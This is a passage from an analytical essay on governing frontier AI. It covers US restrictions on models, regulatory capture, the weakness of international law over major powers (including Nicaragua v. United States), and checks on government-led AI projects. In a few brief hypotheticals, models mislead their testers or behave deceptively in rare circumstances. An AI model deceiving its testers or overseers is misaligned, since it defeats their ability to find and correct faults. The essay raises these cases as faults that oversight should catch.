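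Rivalry may have encouraged these restrictions. A government that fears a foreign power has a reason to let its companies build quickly, but also a reason to keep the results out of foreign hands. The order to Anthropic seems to fit this explanation because it was aimed at foreigners. But it rested on export control law, so it would have been aimed at foreigners even if officials had been worried about American criminals. The limit on GPT-5.6 is more informative because it shut out most Americans too. Officials were probably afraid of what anyone, including foreign rivals, might do with a powerful hacking tool.

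Neither restriction added much correction time, because both ended within three weeks and neither stopped the companies from building their next models. Anthropic did strengthen the safeguards that worried officials, but limiting access to a model also leaves fewer people to notice its other faults. A staged release can still help if the early users include banks and hospitals, because they can repair their own software before hackers get the model, though this doesn't fix the faults in the AI system itself.

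### Lobbying and regulatory capture

Like rivalry, *regulatory capture* can weaken a government's will to restrain its AI companies. Capture happens when an industry comes to dominate the agencies or legislators that oversee it. The economist George Stigler thought this was normal, writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which quotes him, argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few companies control most of the resources.

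International competition also gives lobbyists a patriotic argument against regulation. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI wrote that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Abiri traces the argument back to Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Because the argument works equally well against antitrust law and safety testing, it deserves some suspicion, though it may still be correct in a particular case.

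*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a contest at two levels, in which governments use AI rules to promote their national interests and companies try to influence those rules. If rules differ between countries, companies can move activities to wherever the rules suit them best (*regulatory arbitrage*). Governments could prevent this by agreeing on common rules, but Lancieri expects such agreements to form around clubs of countries with similar interests. The United States and China are unlikely to join the same club. Wu finds that technology companies in both countries act as co-regulators and exploit differences between local governments, so China's one-party system does not prevent this.

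The AI industry was divided in May 2026, so capture alone does not explain the events of that month. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the voluntary review, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic was already withholding Mythos from the public, so a review would have burdened it little and might have slowed less careful competitors. Even while protesting against the June order, the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legally defined process, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). This is consistent with how a cautious company would act if a common rule removes the disadvantage of caution.

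Sacks drew the opposite lesson from Anthropic's caution. He said that because companies were already keeping such models from the public, government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist". His argument holds only until a less cautious company builds a similar model.

Lobbyists can also push for too much regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely sought rules to shut out competitors, but that many other groups would lobby a central AI regulator for their own reasons. Licensed professionals, for example, might want a rule that one of them must review any AI output that competes with their work, which could slow the spread of AI without fixing any faults.

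### How much speed do safety rules cost?

Governments would have less to fear from safety rules that barely slowed their companies down. Nobody seems to have measured how many months a serious rule would delay a frontier developer, so both sides rely on rough comparisons.

The financial cost of regulation looks small. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) cites an estimate that companies spend up to $35,000 a year to comply with the EU's AI Act, not counting certification. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is less than 0.01%. The paper also cites research that found regulatory restrictions cut economic growth by around 0.8% a year between 1980 and 2012, but that figure covers rules of every kind, so we can infer little from it about the effect of a few AI laws.

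Time matters more in a race, and the evidence on approval times is mixed. Baidu waited about six months for approval, but eleven Chinese companies reportedly had theirs within a month of the rules taking effect. Abiri also mentions a British scheme that lets financial companies test products under supervision, which cut their authorisation time by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that a well-funded regulator with firm deadlines can work much faster. But a 9.9-month review would still use up the eight-month lead in the example above.

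Supporters of regulation have defended it with opposite claims about the American lead over China in AI. Around 2023, Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* argued that the lead was large enough to leave time for guardrails. Abiri argues that leads in AI are too brief to justify giving up regulation. He cites a ranking based on users' preferences, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. A government worried about losing its lead might instead conclude from those numbers that it cannot risk even a month's delay.

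A rule that doesn't delay new models gives developers no extra time to fix faults, though it may help them use the time they have. In the earlier example, a team needed eight months to fix each model and a new one arrived every six. If legally required outside audits helped the team finish in six months, the backlog would stop growing without any delay. A government could accept that rule even with a rival close behind. But some faults may take a long time to find however many auditors a company hires, and the only remedy for those is to build the next model later.

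### What remains of premise 2

Premise 2 is right that a host government can restrain its AI companies, and the US government has done so. The premise is much weaker as a prediction of what governments will do. The American restrictions so far have been short, aimed at a visible danger and limited to finished models. Nothing in the record suggests that the Trump administration would hold back the whole industry for a year while China kept going. Another president might be more willing to do so, but would also face competition from China.

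How much a government restrains its AI companies therefore depends on its own position in the race. A government that believes it is three years ahead can order a six-month delay and stay ahead, but one that believes it is level with its rival will find the same order very hard to give. This narrows the contrast in premise 4, because the lack of any authority over states also makes them less willing to use their authority over companies.

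## Does any law or institution have power over states?

States are subject to a great deal of law. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* puts the number of international treaties at more than 250,000. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can order a government to stop an unlawful act and pay for the damage. Anyone who accepts Premise 3, that no authority can impose a common rule on competing states, has to explain why this law doesn't refute it.

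International law binds states mostly by consent. In *On Compliance*, the lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) say its most basic principle is that nobody can legally bind a state without its agreement. Customary law, which grows out of what states generally do and accept as law, is a partial exception. A state can become bound by a customary rule if it stays silent while the rule forms, but a state that objects from the start and keeps objecting is usually exempt.

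### What happens when a state breaks a rule

Suppose two countries have a treaty that requires six months of testing before either deploys a new frontier model, and one of them skips the tests. (The United States and China have no such treaty.) The other country could go through roughly these steps:

1. It complains. No international prosecutor looks for breaches, so somebody has to object, normally the state that the breach has injured. For a few very serious wrongs other states can bring a claim too, as the Gambia did in 2019 when it accused Myanmar of genocide.
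2. It retaliates within the law. It can suspend some of its own obligations towards the offender, in proportion to the injury, until the offender complies. It can't use force.
3. It goes to the ICJ, if the offender has consented. The two states can agree to submit this one dispute, or their treaty can contain a clause that sends disputes to the Court. They may also have made standing declarations that accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance.
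4. If it wins, the offender has a duty under Article 94 of the UN Charter to obey the judgment. There is no appeal.
5. If the offender ignores the judgment, the winner can ask the UN Security Council to enforce it. The Council may order measures such as sanctions but does not have to. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

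Many complaints would end at the third step. States set up the ICJ by treaty and chose not to give it general power over them. Only about 75 of the UN's 193 members have made standing declarations accepting its jurisdiction, often with exceptions, and the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. Anthropic, by contrast, received an order without first having to agree to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction.

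A permanent member of the Security Council can veto the enforcement of a judgment against itself. The Charter requires a country to abstain from Council votes on settling its own disputes peacefully, but doesn't extend that rule to votes on enforcing a judgment.

### Nicaragua v. United States

Nicaragua went through almost the whole procedure against the United States in the 1980s. The Reagan administration was arming and financing the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA had helped mine Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua applied to the ICJ on 9 April 1984. A month later the judges ordered the United States to stop restricting access to the ports, according to the ICJ's official overview of the case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*.

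The two sides first disputed whether they had consented to the court's jurisdiction. Nicaragua relied on two declarations accepting it, its own from 1929 and an American one from 1946. The United States replied that Nicaragua had never completed the formalities for its declaration. Three days before Nicaragua applied, the United States had also announced that it would no longer accept cases about Central America. But it had promised in its 1946 declaration to give six months' notice of any such change, and in November 1984 the judges decided they could hear the case. The following January the United States said it would take no further part, and it later withdrew the 1946 declaration.

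The judges continued without the United States, hearing Nicaragua's lawyers and five witnesses in September 1985 and ruling on 27 June 1986. They found that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, intervened in its affairs and interrupted peaceful shipping. They rejected the American argument that this was collective self-defence on behalf of Nicaragua's neighbours. They ruled that the United States had to stop at once and pay reparations, with the amount to be settled later.

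Even this judgment stayed within the limits of American consent. The 1946 declaration excluded certain disputes under treaties with many parties, and in *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice decided by eleven votes to four that it had to apply this exception. It therefore did not rule on whether the United States had broken the UN Charter, and relied instead on customary law and a 1956 treaty of friendship with Nicaragua.

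The United States did not comply, so Nicaragua turned to the Security Council. On 31 July a draft resolution received eleven votes in favour, but the United States vetoed it. France, Britain and Thailand abstained, according to the German journal Vereinte Nationen (1987). *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua* (Astorga, 1986) requested an emergency meeting under Article 94 on American non-compliance. The next day President Reagan signed a law that authorised more aid to the Contras.

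The American delegate mentioned that law during the Council's debate, according to the United Nations record of 22 October, and argued that nothing in the Charter could "create consent to jurisdiction where none exists". On 28 October the Council voted on a draft that called for "full and immediate compliance" with the judgment. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1986* lists the same result as in July, with eleven votes in favour, three abstentions and an American veto. In November the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, called for compliance in a non-binding resolution, passed by 94 votes to 3.

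American military aid to the Contras ran out in 1988 because the House of Representatives refused to renew it, though the ICJ's judgment may have given opponents of the aid another argument. Nicaragua asked the court for compensation, but the United States never paid any. Nicaragua dropped the case in September 1991, after an election had brought in a government on better terms with Washington.

A permanent member can also use its veto to protect friendly states. Of the eight American vetoes on the UN's list for 1986, five shielded Israel or South Africa. Two of the others concerned Nicaragua, and one concerned the American bombing of Libya.

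Russia and China have both disregarded international rulings against them. In March 2022 the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine. Russia kept fighting, and that September it vetoed a resolution on Ukraine that ten Council members supported, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council. In 2016 a tribunal under the UN's Law of the Sea convention, which China had ratified, rejected China's claim to historic rights over much of the South China Sea. China, which had refused to take part, called the ruling null and void.

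States without a Security Council veto often obey international court rulings. Nigeria handed the disputed Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon after losing at the ICJ in 2002, although the handover took six years.

### Why states keep most rules anyway

Nicaragua's experience fits Waltz's claim that "self-help is necessarily the principle of action in an anarchic order". A government that thinks this way will value a rival's promise to slow down AI only to the extent that it could respond if the rival broke the promise.

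Hedley Bull, another theorist of international relations, agreed that states have no government above them but thought they could still form a society. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he wrote that they do so when they "conceive themselves to be bound by a common set of rules". States make these rules and uphold them themselves, for example through diplomacy or by balancing against a state that grows too strong. Governments respect the immunity of foreign diplomats even when relations are terrible, partly because they have diplomats abroad too. Bull and Waltz disagree about how much order is possible without a higher authority, but they agree that no such authority exists, and premise 3 concerns only that point.

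The best-known claim about how often states keep the rules comes from the international lawyer Louis Henkin, who wrote in *How Nations Behave* that nearly all nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". Chayes and Chayes are sympathetic but point out that people repeat this line without giving evidence for it, and they doubt that anyone could. They ask how a statistician should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think the opposite claim, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, is just as hard to test.

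Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply with treaties, for three reasons. Officials don't have time to reconsider every treaty, so they follow the existing rule by default. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests. Officials also generally feel obliged to obey the law. When a state does break a treaty, Chayes and Chayes are more inclined to blame vague wording or a lack of means to comply than deliberate cheating.

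Their most dramatic example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. State Department lawyers advised that the United States could not lawfully use force against the Soviet missiles in Cuba without approval from the Organization of American States. Chayes and Chayes think the need for that approval helped persuade President Kennedy to begin with a naval quarantine instead of an air strike, although they say it would be foolish to claim that the law decided the matter. Abram Chayes was the State Department's legal adviser at the time, so he knew the episode well but also had some reason to believe that legal advice mattered. Other lawyers thought even the quarantine violated the UN Charter. Any influence the law had depended on American officials who were free to reject the advice.

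International institutions may also work by encouraging people inside a country who want their government to comply, according to the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013). But people who would lose from compliance can organise too. An AI treaty that cost large companies a year's revenue would give those companies a reason to organise against it.

### Do states comply only because treaties require so little?

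Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but think it proves little. They imagine school orchestras that still make few mistakes after a 75% cut in rehearsals. A school board member might conclude that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to sign, and they have little reason to spend years negotiating one they expect everyone to break.

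Downs and colleagues therefore judge a treaty by its *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that requires two AI powers to publish safety reports they already write is shallow, while one that requires both to wait six months before training the next model is deep.

In a model of two countries with 100% tariffs, both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains even more if it cheats while the other keeps its word. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Each country keeps its word only because the other threatens to raise its own tariffs again for a number of periods. A 5% cut needs a threat of two periods of retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate forever can sustain a cut of at most about 37%.

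The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, which include an interest rate of 5%. In the tariff model, the threat of retaliation deters cheating because the victim can always retaliate later. An AI race could be worse in this respect, because if a state could gain a lasting lead by breaking a treaty once, the threat of later retaliation would deter it much less.

The political scientist Robert Keohane surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and the United States faced a serious question about keeping it. Chayes and Chayes cite this survey as a sign that wilful violations are rare, but it could equally mean that the United States seldom promises anything inconvenient.

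Oil tankers provide better evidence for Downs and colleagues, because the rules changed while the industry stayed much the same. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required special ballast tanks instead, which were expensive and reduced cargo space. Compliance became almost perfect. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. However, the penalty may not fully explain the improvement, because a missing tank is also much easier to detect than oil dumped in mid-ocean.

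Penalties have occasionally worked on the United States too. Downs and colleagues thought that governments had agreed to deep cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s partly because the new World Trade Organization (WTO) would automatically authorise retaliation against cheats. In 2003 the WTO ruled against President George W. Bush's steel tariffs. The European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted the tariffs within weeks. The threat came from a trading partner of similar size, acting with the WTO's permission, and not from a higher authority that could force him to comply.

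The United States later blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a dispute can now appeal to a body with no judges, which leaves the ruling pending indefinitely.

Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. But they argue that governments have much less control over those changes.

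### What 224 studies found

Poirier and Hoffman helped conduct a much broader test of treaties, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Poirier told the science magazine Nautilus that the team searched about 24,000 records for quantitative studies of treaties with more than two parties. They found 224 studies, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and analysed 53 treaties.

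The studies measured very different things, so the team converted each result into a Z-score, which is the size of the estimated effect divided by its statistical uncertainty. Z-scores put child labour and trade flows on the same scale, but they mostly measure how confident researchers can be that an effect exists. A tiny effect in a huge dataset can therefore score higher than a large effect in a small one.

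Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful results, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

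In the five subjects where treaties had disappointed, the team compared four optional treaty features. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, appeared to help, and not complaints procedures, oversight or transparency. This is roughly what Downs and colleagues would have predicted. But the comparison left out trade and finance treaties, so it can't show whether enforcement clauses explain their success. Perhaps trading partners don't need such clauses because they can retaliate with tariffs anyway.

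These results are weaker evidence about an AI treaty than they appear. States that accept sanctions in advance may already have intended to comply, in which case the sanctions explain less than the statistics suggest. The finding of "no measurable effect" in five of the six subjects also covers treaties that nobody has studied well, so it does not show that those treaties are useless. The sample excludes treaties between only two countries, which is the kind of agreement that the United States and China might sign.

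*Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites the study as a reason to doubt treaties without enforcement, but still calls an agreement on sharing vaccines essential. One could make the same argument about AI, since a treaty that is unlikely to work may still be better than none. Poirier and Hoffman are more doubtful, because negotiations take time and attention that governments could use elsewhere.

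### AI law leaves out national security

Lawmakers who have written binding rules on AI have mostly exempted the activities that matter most in a race between states. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so the exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. Because of the word "exclusively", a system that also has civilian uses must still meet the Act's rules for those uses. EU legislators had little choice about some of this, since the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states.

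The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it on the day it opened, but China has not signed it. Under Article 3, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. Article 3 also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, so much of the work in an AI race would be exempt even if it had no military purpose.

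Neither text would therefore require a government to slow down if it were rushing to build a military AI system. The government would still have to obey its own constitution, and the laws of war when it used the system. But a foreign government that objected to the project's speed would struggle to name a rule that the project had broken.

### States that do have an authority above them

Some states do answer to a higher authority. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for defying an order about how it disciplined judges, and the European Commission collected the money by holding back EU funds. But Poland had accepted the court's jurisdiction when it joined the EU, and it could have left, as Britain did in 2020.

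According to the course text *Rules and Enforcement*, the political scientist David Lake argues that international politics is inherently hierarchical, with dominant powers exercising authority over weaker countries. If he is right, the United States may be something like a government over a small country that depends on it for defence, and could perhaps impose an AI rule there.

Neither kind of authority reaches the United States or China, so Premise 3 needs narrower wording. Many rules apply to states, and states often keep them, but nobody can impose a rule on a major power that refuses to accept it. The two countries could still agree to the same rule, but each would have to judge whether the other was likely to keep it.

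## Are there fewer checks on AI when the government develops it?

In 2026, people with very different politics proposed that the American government own some or all of the country's AI industry. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for the government to seize the companies under the Defense Production Act without paying their owners.

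According to Premise 5, moving AI development from companies to states removes a restraint. A project owned by the American or Chinese government would have no authority above it, so restraining it would depend on checks inside the country and threats from rivals.

### Which checks would survive

A company that builds frontier AI has other checks on it besides its regulator. Shareholders can replace its directors, customers can leave, and unhappy staff can join a competitor or talk to a journalist. Two common arrangements fall between a regulated company and a government-led project. A *defence contractor* is a private company that sells mainly to the government, and in a *public-private partnership* the government and companies fund and run a project together. The table shows roughly how well each check would work under each arrangement, although a lot would depend on the details of the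 contract or law.

| Check | Regulated company | Defence contractor | Public-private partnership | Government-led project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host government | Regulates from outside | Regulates, but is also the main customer | Regulates a project it helps to run | Regulates itself |
| Courts | Open to the company and its critics | Open, but secrecy hinders some cases | Open, but secrecy hinders some cases | Open, but no company remains to challenge an order |
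| Liability | Victims can claim damages | Partial protection for designs the government approved | Depends on the contract | Victims can claim only where the government has waived its immunity |
| Investors | Can sell or replace directors | Can sell or replace directors | Share control with officials | None |
| Customers | Can go elsewhere | One dominant buyer | Few with real choice | Mostly the government itself |
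| Competitors | Several | A few | Few or none at home | None at home |
| Staff | Can join a rival or speak out | Security clearances limit both | Security clearances limit both | Can resign, but have no rival at home to join |
| Press | Frequent leaks | Classified work is harder to report | Classified work is harder to report | Nearly everything may be classified |

Some of these checks add little time for correcting mistakes. Investors usually want products sooner, and customers can more easily notice that a chatbot gives bad answers than that a model has learned to mislead its testers. Competitors find each other's faults but also push each other to hurry. Losing investors, customers and competitors would therefore have some advantages. An outside regulator would be harder to replace, as would the rivals and former employees who know enough about frontier AI to recognise when something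 is wrong.

Defence contracting shows how much control a government can have over companies it doesn't own. Bostrom points out that the US government is the main customer of companies like Lockheed Martin, decides who gets a security clearance, and places employees in their factories. The companies protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across politically important districts. He suspects that AI companies would find it harder to protect themselves, because they employ few people for their size and the public may blame them for job losses.

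The kind of stake Sanders proposes would formally leave most of the checks in place, but the government would then profit from products it might need to block. Half of Anthropic would have been worth about $650 billion when the company listed in November. With that much to lose, the government could easily become a less demanding regulator.

### Bostrom's case for two decision-makers

Bostrom coined the phrase "dual veto" while arguing against nationalisation. Under his alternative, *open global investment*, one or more private companies would develop AGI, and people all over the world could buy their shares. Even governments that compete with the United States could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. Different classes of share might carry one, ten or a thousand votes, so foreigners could have a share of the profits without an equal share of control.

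The host government would still set safety rules, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force out its foreign shareholders. Since a later president might break that promise, Bostrom suggests giving the government more to lose by breaking it. The company could spread its data centres over several countries. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would stop working unless enough of those governments kept sending approval.

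Under this arrangement, both the company and the government would have to agree to a dangerous step, whereas in a government project only the government would. Bostrom also expects a company to be more open than a project run by the security services, because a company has shareholders and operates under ordinary laws and social norms.

Two features of Bostrom's model could weaken the dual veto. The first is competition between companies. Bostrom accepts that if one company declines to build a harmful product, another may build it, and he treats this as a reason to have only one leading company or very few. The second is how he would deal with rules that cannot keep up with rapid progress. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials working inside the company, or even a formal partnership. But officials who work with a company's engineers every day may come to see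 risks as the engineers do, in which case the government will seldom veto anything the company has let through.

### What is a second veto worth?

Suppose a developer is considering a risky step, such as letting a model design its successor with very little human review. To use invented numbers, a company would approve the step with probability 0.6 and its government with probability 0.7. If both must approve and they judge independently, the step goes ahead with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the government owns the project and decides alone, the probability is 0.70.

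The company veto is much weaker when there are three companies and any of them may act if the government allows it. All three refuse with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so at least one is willing with probability 0.936. Multiplying by the government's 0.7 gives about 0.66. A single company's veto reduced the probability by 0.28, but the vetoes of three competing companies reduce it by only about 0.04, so competition removes roughly five-sixths of the reduction.

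These figures assume that everyone judges independently, which is unlikely if they all read the same test results.

| Who has to agree | How their judgments are related | Probability that the step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Government alone | | 0.70 |
| One company and the government | Independent | 0.42 |
| One company and the government | Half the time independent, half the time the government approves whatever the company approves | 0.51 |
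| One company and the government | The government approves whatever the company approves | 0.60 |
| Any of three companies and the government | All independent | 0.66 |
| Any of three companies and the government | The companies always agree with each other, but the government is independent | 0.42 |
| Any of three companies and the government | The companies are independent, but the government never approves a step that all three reject | 0.70 |

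The dual veto loses much of its value if the government tends to approve what the company approves. Agreement among the companies restores that value, because no rival will then do what a cautious company refused. Companies that shared a safety standard and kept to it could bring the figure of 0.66 back towards 0.42.

The example also assumes that a government judges the same way whether it regulates a project or owns one. As an owner, it might become more careful because it no longer has to worry about several companies racing each other. If its probability of approving the step fell from 0.70 to 0.60, a government-led project would be less likely to take the step than three independent companies under a regulator (0.66). To be less likely to take it than one independent company under a regulator, its probability would have to fall below 0.42. But a government might also become more willing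 to approve the step, since a president who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to beat China would find it embarrassing to stop.

A lower probability isn't always better, since some risky steps are worth taking. A veto can also block a repair.

### Do AI companies ever refuse?

A company's veto has little value if the company never uses it. Anthropic used its veto in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use its model for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused to drop two limits from their contract. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the limits barred the use of the model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

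On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Dubach writes in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* that officials had previously kept that label for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. That evening OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Duffy writes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that within hours the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools.

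Anthropic was willing to lose a major customer over a principle, so a company can refuse in practice. But the Pentagon lost only one supplier and could still get frontier AI, much like in the example with three companies. The dispute was also about how a customer could use an existing model. Deciding not to build a more powerful one would cost a company far more and might be harder.

Some evidence suggests that people inside the companies would like to make that decision. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

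OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. That delay is a small example of a company holding back before a model exists. The rest of the evidence is mostly doubts and promises. Mills's sources are anonymous, and employees who worry about a model cannot necessarily stop their employer from training the next one.

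The companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use would also remove some of the checks in the table, because customers could not find faults in the model and competitors could not examine it. A private company with a secret model would have some of the disadvantages of a government-led project but would not be accountable to voters.

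The article is an example of a check that a government-led project would weaken. More than two dozen people told a reporter about unreleased technology, and the companies had to answer them in public. If they had held security clearances and the models had been classified, some could have gone to prison for talking to the reporter.

### The order against kill switches in private hands

About three months after the quarrel with Anthropic, Trump reduced the control that companies keep over AI they have sold to the military. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, tells military and intelligence agencies how to adopt AI. Under section 2(c), they must ensure that no company or adversary can block the use of a system that soldiers depend on. They must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify such a system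 without the government's knowledge and approval.

Section 3(b) tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies. This includes contracts on which the companies are subcontractors. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year if national security requires it. The text does not specifically mention companies that restrict how the government uses their models, but Nguyen and Horowitz interpret it as covering them and link it to the dispute with Anthropic. Their interpretation seems right, since a company that forbids certain uses is trying to prevent them.

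There are good military reasons for section 2(c). A commander cannot rely on a system that its manufacturer might switch off during a battle, and a hacker who found the off switch could use it too. An elected government also has a much better claim than a company to decide how a country fights.

Still, under the order a company can refuse to sell but has almost no veto after the sale. Even its power to refuse is weak, because section 4(a) directs agencies to prepare to adopt models from several suppliers quickly. This protects the government from depending on one company, but it also makes any one company's refusal easier to ignore.

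The approval requirement could also delay repairs. Suppose a company discovers that a model it has sold to the military behaves deceptively in rare circumstances. If the repair counts as a material change, the company has to wait for permission. Officials have reason to be wary of surprise changes to a military system, and they might approve the repair within hours. But the wait could be much longer if the model is classified and the people who understand the fault lack clearances.

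A week after Trump signed the memorandum, his administration sent the export control letter that made Anthropic take two models offline in an evening. The government could make a company withdraw a product at a few hours' notice, while its own agencies had orders to ensure that no company could cut off the AI they used. Both policies may be defensible, but together they leave very little of a dual veto over AI already in military use.

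NSPM-11 falls far short of nationalisation. It covers systems that national security agencies use, and a company can still choose not to train a new model. Agencies may build AI themselves where a commercial product is unsuitable, but Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes that the government depends on frontier technology it "cannot replicate". His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with President Biden's policy than change. The memorandum requires testing and holds commanders responsible for respecting civil liberties.

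Critics doubt that these safeguards will work. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting caution first to putting speed of adoption first. Nguyen raises the more basic problem that nobody has settled whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress should decide what military AI may do. He would like Congress to write the limits into law. For now the president's own officials interpret them, and section 7 of the memorandum gives nobody else a right to enforce it in court.

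### What could a government project do better?

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a government AI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected some form of it by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government might work with AI companies as the Pentagon does with Boeing, so it would not have to employ every researcher. He was mainly concerned about *superintelligence*, AI much more capable than people in nearly every field, which he considered too powerful a weapon for any CEO to command.

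Aschenbrenner would reject premise 5, because he thinks a government project replaces weak checks with strong ones. American courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the government. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within five days. He also points out that nobody tries to control the government's nuclear weapons by giving private companies their own.

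The comparison with nuclear weapons shows why private control of superintelligence might be dangerous, but it does not show that one government should develop it without a private partner. A company can have the power to refuse to build a weapon without owning the weapon.

#### Racing and security

Aschenbrenner thinks commercial competition could push companies to race through the most dangerous period, and that they would have to coordinate to "spend some of our lead" on safety. A single owner could order a delay. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that a single project would probably reduce racing among Western developers, but think the gain could be small because teams inside one project may still compete, regulation could slow several companies at once, and companies sometimes compete to look safer than their rivals.

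They find the effect on the race with China much harder to predict. Pooling all American computing power could produce a larger lead, and so more time to pause later. But China might pool its own, and a large bureaucracy might slow the American project without making it more careful. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, stopping it at the critical moment would also be politically harder, even if it was well ahead.

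Security affects correction time because a rival that steals a model's weights can wipe out a lead overnight. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) writes that companies did not yet meet level three on a five-level security scale developed at the research organisation RAND, and that keeping out a determined state requires level four or five. Reaching those levels might mean intrusive vetting and work in cramped, windowless rooms without personal phones. Few companies would impose these conditions on their staff while competitors offered better ones.

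But a government can require or provide such security without owning the companies. NSPM-11 already directs agencies to offer willing companies help with vetting staff, protecting data centres and sharing intelligence about threats. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* also argues, in reply to Aschenbrenner, that the Pentagon can protect military secrets without enlisting a whole industry. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure whether a single national project would make theft less likely, because it would be harder to steal from but also a more tempting target.

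Belfield thinks secrecy contributed to several Cold War panics, including American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, because too few people could check the claims. A secret AI project might similarly rush to catch up with a Chinese breakthrough that never happened.

#### Democratic legitimacy

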